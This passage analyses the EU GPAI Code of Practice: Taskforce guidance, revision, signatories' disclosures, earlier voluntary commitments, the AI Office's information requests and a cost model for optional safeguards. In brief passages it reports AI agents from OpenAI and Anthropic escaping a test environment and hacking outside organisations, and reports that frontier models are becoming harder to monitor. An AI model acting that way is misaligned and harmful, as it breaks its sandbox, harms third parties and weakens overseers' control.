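According to Uuk, the AI Office told the meeting that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". A signatory can infer that the Office does not object to all of these clauses, and that a competitor's release does not automatically justify weaker safeguards. The signatory would need evidence that the competitor's model was dangerous and a proper procedure for deciding how to respond.

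The summary leaves out most of what a company would need to know to use a clause safely. It does not define exceptional circumstances or specify how strong the evidence must be. It also leaves unclear whether the company must consult the AI Office first, and whether it may release a model whose risks would be unacceptable if no competitor existed. The Office could not permit such a release, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and contains no exception for competition. A cautious signatory would state in its framework who can invoke the clause and what evidence they need, and would promise to inform the Office before acting.

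### The report on responsibility for risk

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers more detailed help, but with only one commitment. The EU Publications Office issued it on 28 October 2026 and lists its author as DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. The report aims to explain how signatories should interpret Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and what they should do first.

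Most of the report is about Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The measure sets out four responsibilities, which the report calls risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Companies that adopt this arrangement are presumed to comply, but the presumption is conditional, so they can still be unsure whether they have done enough.

The report interprets the measure with the usual methods of EU law. A literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, a systematic one from the surrounding text and related laws, and a teleological one from the purpose of the rule. The report also applies the general principles of proportionality, under which a measure should not demand more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, under which an interpretation should give a rule practical effect.

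An invented case shows how these methods can work together. Suppose a company asks its head of sales to monitor the risks of its models. Measure 8.1 calls for an executive who has no responsibility for the business activities that create the risks. On a literal reading, the company might argue that the head of sales qualifies because developing a model creates risks but selling it does not. The purpose of the measure counts against this, because somebody whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to play down a danger that would delay a release. If the company instead appointed a chief risk officer but gave that person no access to test results, both *effet utile* and Measure 8.2 would count against it. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the responsible people sufficient information, staff, money and computing power. A firm with 20 employees could appeal to proportionality if it relied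 on an outside adviser for part of the work.

After the legal analysis, the report compares the three measures in Commitment 8 with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends priorities for carrying out each measure and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist is probably the most useful part for a company without a large legal department. Such a company can go through it item by item and record what is missing.

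The report is not a set of formal Commission guidelines, and it does not change the Code. A company that completes the checklist gains the presumption in Measure 8.1 only if it also meets that measure's conditions. Still, the Commission would find it awkward to fault a company for following recommendations published by the Commission's own department, so the checklist has more practical weight than the same advice from a law firm would have.

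### Explanations without official standing

The chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code have also explained parts of it in two sets of frequently asked questions and an "Explainer". They wrote these to answer questions from many people who had followed the process. All three texts appear in Zacherl's online edition of the Code. Zacherl refers readers to the AI Office's PDF files for the authoritative text, and to the Commission's own answers to common questions.

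These explanations are valuable because the experts know why they chose particular words in the code. But their mandate ended with the final text, and they cannot decide how the AI Office applies it. If an answer from the chairs conflicted with later guidance from the Office, a signatory would be wise to follow the Office.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a free template for a safety framework. The template has no official standing, but it can help a company remember the many elements that Measure 1.1 requires, including the points during development at which the company will run extra tests, and estimates of when it will have a model that passes its next risk tier. The company still has to choose its own tiers and justify them, and completing the template does not by itself show compliance.

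The AI Office also supplies practical aids. Alongside the form for signing the Code, the European Commission offers a document on submitting material about models with systemic risk. These aids concern procedure and do not change what the commitments mean.

### Formal revision

Only a revision can change the commitments themselves. Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the GPAI Code may be updated to reflect new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with applying the Act. The Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined procedure for these reviews. It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it.

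The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had asked for a faster process. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called for regular reviews and emergency updates, and urged the Commission to present an updating mechanism on the day it published the Code. Independent experts and other interested groups would contribute to the reviews, which could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. Emergency updates "could become effective immediately".

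The Commission adopted the two-year cycle but not the emergency procedure. Updates with immediate effect are hard to reconcile with a voluntary code, because a company is committed only to what it has signed and may withdraw its signature at any time. The drafters could have included a commitment to accept emergency updates, but some companies might then have refused to sign. In an emergency, the AI Office can issue new guidance on the existing measures, and the Commission can use its powers under the Act to request measures from a particular company.

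It is also unclear from the FAQ what happens to a signatory that declines an updated text. The signatory might be able to rely on the 2025 version for as long as that version remained adequate, or the Commission might treat it as a non-signatory that has to show alternative adequate means of compliance. The answer will affect how much pressure companies feel to accept stricter commitments.

There was no sign of a review of the Code by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list one among the topics the AI Board discussed on 18 November, which included industrial AI, market surveillance and the Board's own rules. The first review is due by July 2027. If it took as long as the original drafting, the AI Office would have had to start in October 2026 to finish on time, so a shorter procedure now seems more likely.

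Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are correct, the AI Office may need to reconsider what counts as appropriate monitoring under Measure 3.5. It could do this through guidance, but adding a new minimum requirement would require changing the Code.

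### Speed, openness and authority

The ways of supplementing a signed code differ in how quickly they can address a problem, who can take part, and how far a company can rely on the result.

| Route | Speed | Openness to outsiders | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce discussion | Four meetings in the first six months | Only members attend; the public receives summaries | Indicates how the AI Office reads the Code |
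| Report on Commitment 8 | Appeared 15 months after the Code | Anyone can read it | Official publication, but not binding |
| Guidance from the AI Office or Commission | No fixed timetable | The Office may consult the public | Not binding, but signatories read the safety chapter in line with it |
| Drafters' explanations | No formal procedure | Anyone can read them | Evidence of what the drafters meant |
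| METR's template | No formal procedure | Anyone can use it | None |
| Formal revision | A review at least every two years | Procedure not yet settled | New commitments for companies that sign |

Taskforce discussions suit problems that appear suddenly and the AI Office does not yet understand well, such as a new way of monitoring models. They are much less suitable for marginal-risk clauses, because a decision to relax safeguards could affect people who are not in the discussions. The conditions for using such a clause should at least be in published guidance, and preferably in the Code, where an adequacy assessment would cover them.

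A long report takes time to produce, but it can include the reasoning behind its conclusions. A company that disagrees with the reading of Measure 8.1 can then look for the mistaken step and reply to it. If the only source is a sentence in a meeting summary, the company has much less to respond to.

### Guidance that outsiders cannot fully see

The Taskforce's meetings are closed to the public, and its summaries are brief. Werner reports that the AI Office has committed to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a company is unlikely to describe a security weakness or an unreleased model if its competitors' customers and potential attackers can read the minutes.

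Short summaries can also leave readers with different impressions. Uuk describes marginal-risk clauses as allowing a provider to consider deploying unsafe models if its competitors did so. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes them as covering a decision to advance a model's capabilities, while its other summary refers to a change in the provider's safety approach. These differ because a company could release a more capable model with all its safeguards in place, or keep the same model and remove some of them. People who attended the meeting presumably know which the AI Office meant.

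Non-signatories are at a particular disadvantage. The Commission expects them to compare their methods with the measures in the Code, so they need to know how the AI Office reads those measures. If the Office had explained a measure more fully in the Taskforce, a non-signatory might misread the measure when preparing its comparison. It could avoid this by signing, but the Office has promised that signing is voluntary, and access to an explanation of the law should not depend on signing.

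Rightsholders, researchers and downstream companies worry instead that the companies under supervision may persuade their supervisor to accept less. The Taskforce is modelled on the permanent taskforce for the EU's code on disinformation, which has a broader membership because fact-checkers and civil-society groups have signed that code alongside the platforms. Only model providers can sign the GPAI Code. The AI Office may collect views from third parties for the Taskforce, but it decides whom to ask and when.

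The AI Act Advisory Forum gives outsiders another way to reach the Office. It advises the Commission and the AI Board, and has two co-chairs, one for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests. At the Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Forum could become a check on guidance about the Code, but only if the Office brings it such guidance or members raise the subject.

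As a simpler remedy, the AI Office could publish any general interpretation it gives the Taskforce, as a question and answer without company names. This would not reveal trade secrets, because a rule about when companies may relax their safeguards is not a trade secret. Non-signatories would have the same explanation as Taskforce members, and a photographer or a safety researcher could object before companies build their procedures around it.

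## Do companies follow what a code only encourages?

Large AI companies publish a good deal about their models, but there is little evidence that they do so because the GPAI Code encourages it. The final Code has no performance indicators, so signatories do not have to report whether they do what it only encourages. The evidence is indirect, mainly what companies publish, how well they have kept other voluntary promises, and what the AI Office asks them.

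### Who signed the GPAI Code

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 companies in April 2026, but only 21 by the start of August. The list was unchanged on 9 September 2026.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed as signatories without restriction | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
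| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list (examples) | Alibaba, DeepSeek |

Eight companies disappeared from the Commission's page between April and August: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One new company, AI Studio Delta, appeared. The Commission gave no reason there for the removals. The eight may have withdrawn before enforcement began, or the Commission may have concluded that they did not provide general-purpose models. None is a major model developer, so their absence changes little in practice.

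xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta refused the whole Code, arguing among other things that it went beyond the AI Act. TechInformed also noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed.

All five encouragements are in the Transparency and Copyright chapters, so they are not addressed to xAI or Meta. Both can still publish the same material, so they are a useful comparison for judging whether the Code has changed what signatories do.

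### What five signatories publish

Two of the encouragements should produce public evidence if companies follow them. Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing their model documentation, and Measure 1.1 of the Copyright chapter encourages them to publish an up-to-date summary of their copyright policy. The table gives examples of documentation from before and after the Code appeared in July 2025, and the status of copyright summaries in early December 2026.

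| Company | Documentation before the Code | Documentation since the Code | Public summary of copyright policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model card for Claude 2, July 2023 | System card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Not established |
| Google | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | Model card for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not established |
| Microsoft | Technical report on Phi-4, December 2024 | Not established | Not established |
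| Mistral | Paper on Mistral 7B, October 2023 | Model card for Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Not established |
| OpenAI | System card for GPT-4, March 2023 | System card for GPT-5, August 2025 | Not established |

A model card or system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A company marked "Not established" may still have published something relevant. A copyright summary, for example, could be on a legal page or in a help centre, under a title that does not mention the Code. The summary should describe the policy that the company adopted under Article 53, and a checker would also need to know when the company last updated the summary. A general statement that the company respects creators, or instructions for blocking its web-crawler, would not be enough.

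It is also unclear whether each company has documented its late-2026 models as fully as those in the table. Measure 1.2 recommends only that companies consider publishing, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that published nothing followed it.

A company that publishes a system card may still leave out much of what the encouragement covers. The measure refers to the information that signatories must document, which includes a model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use, while system cards concentrate on tests and safeguards. In its technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, training computation or method of building the dataset, citing competition and safety. A researcher would learn almost nothing from the report about the energy used in training. Mistral discloses more about some of its models by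 releasing their parameters, which lets anyone examine their size and architecture.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness more broadly, scoring large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the year the Code appeared. Companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people use their models after release. IBM, which has signed the Code, scored 95, and xAI scored 14.

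The fall should not be blamed on the Code, which had been in use for only a few months. The two averages are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The gap between IBM and xAI is weak evidence that signing makes companies more open, because a company that is already open has less to lose by signing. But the index shows no sign of a general move towards publication after July 2025.

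### Why publication does not prove that the encouragement worked

Most of the companies in the table had begun publishing model documentation well before the Code existed. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 more than two years before the Code's final text appeared. Such documents help companies attract customers, reassure investors and answer critics, and researchers had been asking for them for years. To show that the encouragement had an effect, one would need to find something that a company began to publish, or published in more detail, because of the Code.

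Meta's disclosures make it harder to credit the Code for companies' openness. In its model card for Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, Meta disclosed that training had taken more than 39 million hours of processor time and estimated the resulting carbon emissions. Meta later refused to sign the Code, but it had already been more open about these two items than several companies that did sign.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, has also given some developers a legal reason to publish. It applies to those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above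 $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the role of outside evaluators.

A developer can satisfy California's reporting rule by including the information in a system card. A system card that Anthropic or OpenAI publishes in 2026 may therefore fulfil a duty in California and follow a recommendation in Europe. The company would probably have published it without the recommendation. This explanation is weaker for Mistral, whose 2025 revenue was probably below the threshold for the heavier duties.

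SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's architecture, number of parameters or energy use, all of which are on the EU's Model Documentation Form. Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, but neither law requires a summary of an EU copyright policy. The copyright summary is therefore a better test than the system card of whether companies do what the code only encourages, because they have fewer other reasons to publish one. However, evidence on whether they publish these summaries is missing.

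A more convincing study would take the items on the Form that no law requires companies to publish and record which ones each company disclosed for models released before July 2025 and for later models. It would then compare signatories with Meta and xAI. If signatories began to disclose energy use while the others did not, the Code would be a plausible cause. The result would still be open to doubt, because there are only two obvious non-signatories and companies were not assigned to the groups at random. Asking companies why they changed would help, though they would have an interest in crediting the Code.

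Companies' record on the mandatory summary of training content is another reason not to assume that they follow recommendations. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to publish the summary. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many companies had provided only sketchy information, or none. Some of the delay may have been lawful, because older models are still in their grace period. But companies that put off a duty until enforcement began are unlikely to have rushed to do something optional in the same period, unless it took little money or effort or served their interests.

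### What happened to earlier voluntary promises

Studies of other voluntary promises have larger samples and include scores, but none of them tests whether companies follow an encouragement. Companies are presumably more likely to do what they promised than what they were only advised to do.

#### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model), and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

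*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against the eight commitments, using a detailed scoring scheme and only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

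The study measures only what outsiders can verify, so a company that scored zero on security may still have had strong defences and not disclosed them, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. This limitation hardly matters for the two encouragements in the table above, because the encouraged step is publication itself.

Unlike the GPAI Code, the White House commitments were not backed by law. A company that broke one risked bad publicity and perhaps a complaint that it had misled consumers, but no regulator was responsible for checking. The Code's encouragements are weaker in one respect, because signatories do not promise to follow them. But signatories are already preparing much of the same information for a regulator, so following an encouragement may take very little extra work. For example, a company that has written a copyright policy for the AI Office could summarise it in an afternoon.

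#### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could fairly easily check whether a company had kept the promise.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published following the summit. They used 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities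 at which they would stop development.

The companies had promised to publish frameworks, and the researchers judged the content by a stricter standard than that promise, so these scores do not show that companies broke their word. Most of the companies published a document, which was easy to check, but it often lacked the details that would have constrained them. The same distinction between form and substance arises with the GPAI Code, where encouraging companies to publish a copyright summary could result in a page on every company's website with little that rightsholders could use.

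The Code has also since strengthened the Seoul promise for its signatories. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to having a framework with prescribed elements and must give that framework to the AI Office. Good frameworks in late 2026 would be poor evidence that voluntary promises work, since the largest developers now have binding reasons in Europe and California to write such frameworks.

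#### The disinformation code after 2025

The EU's code on disinformation is the closest European parallel, because it began as a voluntary code and the EU later tied it to a law. The 2022 version had 44 commitments and 128 measures, on subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts and cooperation with fact-checkers. Unlike signatories of the GPAI Code, platforms could sign up to only the commitments and measures they considered relevant to their services.

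On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From 1 July 2025, when the change took effect, the independent auditors who examine the largest platforms every year had to check whether those platforms kept their commitments under the code.

Before the code's status changed, platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would take. *Big Tech Is Backing Out of Commitments Countering Disinformation*, by the Berlin research organisation Democracy Reporting International (2025), compared them with the earlier lists and found that the large platforms had cut the number of measures by nearly a third. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking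 commitments before the change. X, then called Twitter, had already left the whole code in 2023.

The most natural explanation is that companies became more careful about what they promised once an auditor would check it. But US politics changed in the same months, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, before the EU's change took effect, and other platforms were also reconsidering such work.

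The platforms dropped commitments, whereas an encouragement in the GPAI Code is not a promise, so a signatory that dislikes one can ignore it and stay in the Code. The episode is more relevant to what would happen if the AI Office turned encouragements into commitments. Some companies might then refuse the whole revised chapter, because they cannot opt out of individual measures.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

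The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Each was headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, writes that the requests were less simple than that title suggests. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv explained that if a company does not reply, the Office can send a second request, and the Commission can fine the company if it still does not reply.

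One set of requests covered copyright and transparency, and the other covered safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Office had contacted developers that had not published the mandatory summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. The Office sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said it had left out certain providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

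Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, pointed out in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact, and that the Commission had not confirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A company on the list of recipients was therefore not necessarily under greater suspicion than one that was absent from it.

By October the Commission had confirmed information requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information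 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report, the AI Office asked for more because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before the company has placed it on the market.

The Commission followed up in November. Uuk reported that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

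The table compares the subjects reported so far with the rules behind them.

| Subject of the questions | Companies asked | Basis in the Act or the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Developers that had not published one | Duty in Article 53, with a mandatory template |
| Compliance with EU copyright law | More than 30 companies | Duty in Article 53; measures in the Copyright chapter |
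| Protection of models against theft by people or AI | Some developers of the most advanced models | Duty in Article 55; Commitment 6 |
| Access for outside evaluators, and use of their safety advice | Some developers of the most advanced models | Evaluation duty in Article 55; detailed measures in the Safety and Security chapter |
| Monitoring of models after release | Some developers of the most advanced models | Mitigation duty in Article 55; Measure 3.5 |
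| Serious incidents and changes made in response | OpenAI and Anthropic | Duty in Article 55; Commitment 9 |

None of these subjects is one of the Code's five encouragements. There is no report that the AI Office asked why a company had not published its model documentation or a summary of its copyright policy. The requests may contain more detailed questions than the public accounts describe, so the AI Office could have asked about either in passing.

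The Office would have some room to ask a signatory about its copyright policy. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an official online edition of the provision on information requests, the Commission uses these requests to assess compliance with the Act and must state their legal basis and purpose. A question about the policy itself is plainly relevant to compliance. A company might attach a public summary, which the Office might find useful, but a company without one could answer just as well by sending the full policy. If the Office asked a signatory to justify not having a public summary, the signatory could reasonably reply that the Act does not require one.

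The Office's question about outside evaluators is a less clear case. Article 55 requires evaluation of models with systemic risk but does not expressly require outsiders to take part. The Code commits signatories to involving them in most cases. So the Office does appear to ask about steps that the Act leaves open, but this is different from asking about steps that the Code itself leaves open.

### How much the Office can check

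Few people are available for this work, and published figures differ. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

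The Office is due to get more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people, while Politis reported about 40 additional posts during 2027. These are probably the same recruitment, but the difference in timing matters because staff hired in 2027 cannot help the Office read replies in 2026. The Office also has the support of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies. Even so, Politis reported that policymakers and AI experts have questioned whether the Office has enough people for its growing workload.

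The Office has several serious incidents to investigate, and some companies still lack the mandatory summary of training content, so it has little reason to spend time on measures the code only encourages. It may struggle to verify even the firm duties. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other civil-society organisations complained that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the capacity to check matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

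More staff would solve only part of this problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when testing can stop, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. An inspector with full access to the test results could confirm that a model had passed without learning why the company chose that test. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing how companies should decide.

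Checking the encouraged publications would take far less effort. In a few days, one person could visit the websites of all 21 unrestricted signatories and record which had published a copyright summary, which items of model documentation were public, and when each page had last changed. The AI Office, a university or a rightsholders' association could do this without a formal request. Repeating the check each year would show whether practice was changing, but not why.

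## When is optional content better than a firm requirement or silence?

An encouragement is worth including in a code when a step may prove useful and somebody will later check whether it did. Drafters should usually require a step that very probably works and leave out one that very probably does not. The choice also depends on who needs flexibility and who needs predictability.

### Flexibility and predictability

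Flexibility is room to choose a method and change it later, while predictability is knowing in advance what the authorities will accept. Both matter to providers, regulators and the public, but for different reasons.

| | What flexibility offers | What predictability offers |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Cheaper methods, or ones that suit an unusual model | Budgets and release dates that a late objection will not upset |
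| Regulators | A response to new dangers without amending the text | Equal treatment of companies, and quicker checks |
| The public | Better safeguards as soon as they exist | Protection that people can count on and compare |

Needs differ within each group. A large developer with its own safety researchers may want freedom to try new methods, while a start-up without a lawyer may prefer a list of steps to follow. Predictable rules also help an authority with few staff. An official can check in minutes whether a reply arrived within 14 days, but needs an expert to judge whether a risk estimate is state of the art.

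Flexibility for one group can make things less predictable for another. For example, the option to estimate risks in words suits providers but makes it harder for outsiders to compare their estimates.

Optional content can describe one acceptable way to comply while leaving companies free to choose another. Measure 8.1 of the Safety and Security chapter does this for assigning responsibility for risk. The recommendation to follow "established protocols" for record-keeping adds little, because it doesn't name the protocols and companies were already free to choose their methods.

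### Rules, standards and soft law

Economists who study law distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles the details in advance, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves an authority to settle them after the event. (This sense of "standard" has nothing to do with harmonised standards.)

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person must predict how an authority will interpret them, and the authority must then interpret them case by case. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule if it costs them less to find out what it requires.

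A rule is worth drafting when the same question comes up often. Downstream companies may send a provider hundreds of requests for information a year, so a single 14-day deadline for replying can prevent many arguments. The drafters expected Article 55 to cover only a handful of companies, whose models differ, so a detailed rule on how to estimate the chance of losing control of a model would take a lot of work and apply to few cases. But a standard such as "appropriate" gets much of its content from past disputes, and regulators can't wait until after a catastrophe to work out what it requires.

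Kaplow treated the level of detail in a law as a separate question from the choice between rules and standards. Whether the text is binding is separate from both. For example, the encouragement to publish an up-to-date copyright summary is precise, but companies don't have to follow it. The commitment to "appropriate" safety mitigations is binding even though its wording is loose. Drafters who want to avoid a premature rule can therefore loosen the wording or make the provision optional. Looser wording makes more sense when the goal is clear and only the method is in doubt, as with safety mitigations. An optional provision is better when it is unclear whether companies should take the step at all, or when the law does not require it.

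Lawyers use the term "soft law" for texts that influence conduct without binding anyone. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, published by an association of technology companies, Padova and Thess (2024) argued that codes suit fast-changing technologies because the regulated companies contribute their expertise. They cited Carl Vander Maelen's article on EU codes of conduct, *Hardly law or hard law?*, for an overview of how such codes differ in function and legal effect.

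They also found the record mixed. A study for the Commission credited the EU's disinformation code with positive results, but six years after the EU's data protection law entered into force, authorities had approved only two transnational and six national codes under it. Legal observers blamed the cost and the slow procedure. Soft law is therefore not always quick, and an encouragement that takes as long to negotiate as a commitment loses one of its main advantages. Padova and Thess recommended setting the level of detail separately for each obligation. The same approach makes sense for deciding what to leave optional, because the reasons differ from one measure to the next.

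### A safeguard that may not work

An invented example shows how to compare the choices. Suppose a new safeguard would cost each of ten providers €2 million a year, or €20 million in total. There is a 30% chance that it works, in which case it would prevent €50 million of harm a year if all ten used it. If it does not work, it would prevent no harm. Two years of use will show whether it works. If it does, a revised code will require it for two more years. If not, all the providers will drop it.

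**Requiring the safeguard at once** is worth €8 million on average:

- In the first two years, the providers spend 2 × €20 million = €40 million. The average saving is 30% × 2 × €50 million = €30 million, so the net result is a loss of €10 million.
- In the last two years, a working safeguard produces a net gain of 2 × (€50 million − €20 million) = €60 million. There is a 30% chance of this, so the average gain is €18 million.
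- The total is −€10 million + €18 million = €8 million.

**Encouraging the safeguard** is worth €15 million if three of the ten providers adopt it. They bear 30% of the costs and produce 30% of the savings, so the average loss in the first two years is only €3 million. Everyone still learns whether the safeguard works, so the later gain is again €18 million.

**Silence** is worth nothing. Nobody spends money on the safeguard, and nobody discovers whether it works.

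The result depends on the chance of success, *p*. In millions of euros, a requirement is worth 100*p* − 40 over the first two years and 60*p* over the last two, for a total of 160*p* − 40. An encouragement provides 30% of the requirement's value in the first two years and all of its value in the last two, for a total of 90*p* − 12.

| Chance that the safeguard works | Require at once | Encourage, 30% uptake | Silence |
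|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −€24 million | −€3 million | €0 |
| 30% | €8 million | €15 million | €0 |
| 40% | €24 million | €24 million | €0 |
| 50% | €40 million | €33 million | €0 |

Requiring the safeguard is best when its chance of success exceeds 40%, and silence is best when that chance is below about 13%. Above 40%, using the safeguard saves more than it costs on average, even during the trial. This threshold is the yearly cost divided by the yearly saving, or €20 million ÷ €50 million. If the safeguard could prevent €200 million of harm a year, the threshold would fall to 10%. It can therefore make sense to require a safeguard against a severe risk even if it will probably turn out to be useless.

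All of the encouragement's net value comes from the last two years, when the safeguard is no longer optional. If no provider adopts the safeguard, nobody learns anything, and the encouragement is worth the same as silence. If three providers adopt it and keep it for all four years without anyone reviewing the results, the average loss is €6 million, which is worse than silence. A requirement also needs a review, since without one it would lose €20 million on average over four years.

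It is also doubtful whether three providers would volunteer. Each spends €4 million over two years and prevents €3 million of harm on average, so it would lose money even if it received the whole benefit. If the benefit goes to the public instead, a volunteer spends €4 million and helps produce the evidence for a requirement that will cost it more, while the other seven providers learn from the trial without paying for it. A volunteer therefore needs some other reason to take part, such as a better reputation or unusually low costs.

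The example assumes that three companies are enough for a fair test. This may be wrong for a security measure, because attackers could turn to the seven companies without it. The trial would then prevent less harm than expected, and might make a good measure look useless.

### How well "comply or explain" works

Corporate governance codes use "comply or explain", a method between recommending a step and requiring it. A company may depart from a provision but must publish its reasons. The UK's 1998 Combined Code, on how listed companies should run their boards, worked this way, and EU law now requires listed companies to explain departures from their codes. Regulators still adopt the method for new subjects. *FCA moves to ‘comply or explain’ approach for UK sustainability reporting* (Wright, 2026) described one such change by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in September.

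The European Commission's *Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) set out what a company should explain:

- how it has departed from the recommendation;
- its reasons;
- how it took the decision;
- when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
- what it does instead, where applicable, and how this achieves the same aim.

In the same document, the Commission recommended that codes clearly separate the parts companies must follow, the parts subject to comply or explain, and the purely voluntary parts. This advice was for corporate governance codes, but following it would have made the GPAI Code easier to use. The Content-Marking Code comes closer to this separation because it defines its verbs.

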